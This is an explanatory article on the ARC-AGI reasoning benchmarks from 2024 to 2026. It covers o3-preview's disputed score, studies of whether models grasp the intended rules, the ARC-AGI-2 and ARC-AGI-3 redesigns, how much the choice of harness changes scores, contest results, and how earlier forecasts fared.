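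Marcus accepted that the test followed the rules. Chollet had intended the training set to be used this way, and each evaluation task has its own rule, so memorized answers would not have helped. Most of the leading Kaggle teams had also used far more practice puzzles; the Cornell-led team's largest collection had 400,000. These facts are good evidence that o3 had no unfair advantage over the other entries, but they do little to justify comparing it with people, who manage without 300 practice puzzles.

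It is still unclear how much the training helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC and scored lower, but according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it was also a different model and had less computing power. In the same article, ARC Prize wrote that the preview had been trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would mean 750 tasks, hundreds of them from the evaluation sets. The wording is probably loose, since the earlier statement was more specific.

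A leak is also conceivable, because OpenAI's servers had received the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. But those prompts did not contain the answers to the test grids, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them.

### Is it only trial and error?

In a paper subtitled "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI", Pfister and Jud argue that ARC puzzles are an unusually convenient kind of problem. Every rule combines a small number of basic operations, so a solver never has to work out how to frame the problem. It can also test each candidate rule on the demonstration pairs, as often as its budget allows, before answering. Most real problems are different. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver may not get a second try. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 got its score by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and that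 this method cannot be a basis for AGI.

Their point about the format is good, since the organizers themselves had said that brute-force search would solve ARC with unlimited computing. The argument is weaker as an account of o3 because it relies on Chollet's speculation that o3 conducts a vast search. Chollet also pointed out that o3's "programs" are written in ordinary language, so the system cannot run them on the demonstration pairs as Greenblatt's could, and a model has to judge whether they work. And o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task, whereas Greenblatt's system scored far lower with 2,048 programs. Each sample is long enough to contain many discarded ideas, but a system that scores this high with six samples must be selecting ideas well.

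Mitchell at first described the larger run as "brute-force compute" but withdrew the term because the model generates its attempts intelligently. She was more interested in whether o3 understood the puzzles through general concepts or through patterns that happened to give the right answer. The Kaggle winners had disappointed her for a related reason. They relied on extensive practice and many candidate answers, whereas ARC appealed to her because a solver should need neither.

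Mitchell and her colleagues later examined this question with the released o3 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles that each focus on one concept, such as inside and outside, and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. With the grids given as text, o3 got about 76% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

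In one puzzle, for example, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numbers that stand for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The comparison with people is somewhat uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind another 19% of the human answers, and because people saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits, which make shortcuts of this kind more likely. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it found the answer, although the rules matched the output grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

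Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models' consistency in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tried got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models' internal representations of puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, grouped together even when the rules were quite different. The models seem to form some general concepts, but they often fail to apply a rule consistently.

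## How the conclusions held up in 2025 and 2026

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse on the puzzles than o3-preview had the previous December. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, it often returned no answer. It solved 82% of the 37 tasks it answered, but answers to easy tasks tend to come back first, so ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and given it less computing power than the preview.

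The public therefore could not buy access to the system that scored 87.5% in December 2024. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed at that level for about $12 per task, roughly 1/390 of the cost of the larger o3-preview run, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor set, the released o3 scored 1.9% at the low setting and 2.9% at the medium setting. Both scores were far below 30%, the upper limit Chollet had guessed for o3-preview.

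### How ARC-AGI-2 answered the old flaws

The organizers published ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after working on it since late 2021. It keeps the format of the first set. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains what they changed.

Chollet and colleagues wrote tasks for ARC-AGI-2 that combine several rules, to make brute-force search less useful. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Other tasks have many steps that each depend on the one before, or symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. The program that won in 2020 scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. The ARChitects' 2024 system fell from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise.

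To even out the difficulty, they tested candidate tasks on 407 people and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. To limit leaks, they used 120 semi-private tasks for the scores entrants see during a contest and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. The slightly larger sets reduce the effect of luck only a little. For a system that solves 85% of such tasks, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points with 120 tasks and 3.6 with 100.

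On average, people solved 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 test grids they attempted. This figure is more informative than the organizers' frequent claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, which is true by construction because they discarded every task that fewer than two testers had solved. The average is close to the 60% that online workers had scored on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, although the new testers earned far more, at least $115 for 90 minutes plus $5 per correct task. People did about as well as before but the 2024 programs scored far lower, so those programs must have relied heavily on features of the old tasks.

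### The 2025 contest

The ARChitects' general method carried over to the new tasks better than their program did. The 2025 contest ran on ARC-AGI-2 from 26 March to 3 November and drew 1,455 teams. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a team called NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set, at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. MindsAI, which had given up a prize in 2024 to keep its code private, published it this time and came third with 12.64%. All three teams relied on test-time training.

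NVARC reused the ARChitects' design but trained its model on many more practice puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the version that the team released. It uses Qwen3, an open language model with four billion weights, and cuts the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, enough for the ten colours and a few markers. NVARC trained this model on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. For each contest task, the program briefly retrains the model, searches branch by branch for likely grids, and scores them across altered versions of the task, much as the ARChitects' program did.

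NVIDIA, which employs both members of the team, wrote that this small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It easily beat o3, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released late in 2025, scored 31% for $0.81 per task with no special software around it.

The paper prizes went to some much smaller systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million weights and revises a draft answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. These results are good evidence that better methods can make up for a much smaller model, at least up to a point. Progress since then has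 been slow. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that, a year later, an improved version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Refinement loops and absorbed puzzles

The organizers' new explanation for the progress of 2025 was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback on its quality. Chollet and colleagues apply the term to methods that evolve programs, to test-time training (where the network's weights serve as the program), and to reasoning models that check and correct their own chains of thought.

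The concept is too broad to explain much about why one system beats another, but it does describe a real way to raise accuracy by spending more. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a loop of this kind, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

Chollet and colleagues add that such loops work reliably only where the model already knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers. They suspect that models now have enough knowledge of ARC itself. In its written reasoning on one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the standard ARC colours, although the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

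This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles had been on GitHub since 2019. It is not evidence that Google trained the model specifically to solve them, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the score. Knowing the colour names is not enough to solve a task. Their concern is that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones so closely that practice on the public tasks helps with the hidden ones. That is a considerable retreat from the earlier case for ARC, which was that nobody could prepare for it.

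### Scores in late 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster than those on ARC-AGI-1 ever had. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the best verified system by February 2026 was Land's own program, which generates many candidate answers and then judges between them. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. By the middle of the year, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per task, according to *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026).

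ARC Prize's *Results* gives the position in November. The table shows a selection, with the released o3 for comparison.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
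| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% | not listed |
| OpenAI o3 (medium) | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | not listed |

Ten entries on the page have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the earliest from June 2026. They may all be failing the same one or two tasks. The original set is now saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the top systems. It also understates large differences among lower-scoring systems. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on contest hardware, is 11 points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and 53 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

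### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a coloured grid and a list of legal moves but isn't told the rules or the goal. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than people needed on their first try.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and still only 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same new model. The main difference was the harness, the software that feeds the model the game and passes on its moves.

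ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 98.6% for about $17,000 with the adapter. With the adapter, the model could reuse earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

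The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%, to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, above the 97.7% that ARC Prize lists for Claude. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapter is closer to how people would use the models.

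Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect on the public games. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The score with Schema is somewhat inflated, because the team took any game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort, and kept the better result. Even so, the model plainly had abilities in July that did not show in the official test.

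Greenblatt's program had done something similar for GPT-4o in 2024. The organizers concluded then that scores should be reported along with the amount of computing used. By 2026, readers also needed to know which harness was used.

### Four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize announced the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The programs ran offline, and the winners published their code.

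The result is unlikely to be luck. With 120 tasks, a score of 91.25% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so Chen finished more than two standard errors above the target. Three other teams also passed it. Entrants could not tune their programs to the private tasks, because the public standings used the semi-private set. The hardware allowance was larger than in 2024 but still modest, at four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors for 12 hours. Each run covers both hidden sets, which leaves three minutes per task.

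EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Chen met the prize's original condition, though according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score in 2026 would have won regardless because it was the track's final year.

Neither article explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's gains in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which could describe almost any entry. Nguyen and Trinh, who also competed, describe in much more detail what the limits allowed, although their best score was 56.67% on the semi-private set.

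They tried three open models. The first was NVARC's grid-predicting model, which averaged about 29% as released. Further training on real ARC tasks and better scheduling brought it to 33%. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles and checked that each one ruled out a shortlist of similar rules, but training on these did not help. Synthetic data may still be useful, since NVARC had already used a great deal of it and the new puzzles looked quite unlike real ones.

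Their second model was Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons in words before it answers. The twelve-hour limit allowed about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. They therefore gave every input a long first attempt before starting any second one, and cut off the reasoning at a fixed length. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program and ran it on the demonstration pairs. The score rose from 27% to 44%, about what ARC Prize had measured for the same model with no time limit. Most of the gain came from this procedure rather than from extra training.

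The third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion weights divided among many small subnetworks called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, but all of them take up memory. Nguyen and Trinh deleted the least useful experts, leaving 296 of the 512 in each layer, and used most of the freed memory to work on more tasks at once. With a tool for checking its programs, this model reached 56.67%.

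The Cornell-led team's 2024 finding that program-writing and grid-predicting models solve different tasks later got only weak support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with a solver that contains no neural network, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is two or three points above what NVARC's program usually scores alone, but repeated runs of the same system can differ by about that much.

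The 2024 target seems never to have been met. No open system has a published score of 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 within the 2024 limits, probably because the contests moved to ARC-AGI-2 and nobody had a reason to try. A program that solves 91% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks would very likely reach 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though it might not fit on a single P100.

### The forecasts, one by one

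*Within 12 to 24 months, every frontier system will use search while answering.* This forecast came true within about a year if long reasoning counts as search. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC scores for models that reason before answering. On one easy puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. If only the kind of guided search that Chollet imagined o3 using counts, the forecast remains unproven because the companies do not publish enough detail.

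*Test-time training will come into wide use from 2026.* As of December 2026, this forecast looks wrong or at least early. Test-time training dominated the ARC contests of 2024 and 2025, but there is little sign of it in commercial products. Even on contest hardware, Nguyen and Trinh did far better with reasoning models that kept their weights fixed during the run than with NVARC's model, which retrains for each task.

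The organizers extrapolated that a system like Greenblatt's would reach 85% if it sampled about 100 million programs per task from the same model. Nobody ran the experiment, and it soon became pointless because most of the progress came from better models rather than more samples. Imbue later scored 95% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for only $8.71 per task, using a similar approach with a newer model.

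Chollet guessed that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and that o3 would score under 30%. His guess about people is still unresolved, because the organizers tested a broad sample of the public and reported averages. Gemini 3 Pro passed 30% less than a year after he made the guess, and GPT-6.2 now scores above 95%.

In January 2026, the organizers qualified their claim that new ideas are needed. Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to 85% accuracy on the first two ARC sets. They still thought that reaching it efficiently required "fundamental science and new ideas." Eleven months later, four teams reached that accuracy within the contest's limits.

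Whether that refutes them depends on what efficiency means. The limits cap the computing a program uses while answering, but not what went into training the model beforehand. By Chollet's 2019 definition, which counts prior knowledge against a system, a downloaded model trained on much of the internet is not efficient. A network that starts without such knowledge is a better test of the claim. According to Faisal, one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, which is higher than the 2025 winner's score but far below 85%.

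The organizers kept their promise to continue the contest until someone publishes an efficient solution, and they are now retiring ARC-AGI-2 from the official contest. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed, and Tufa Labs leads with 72.56%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.
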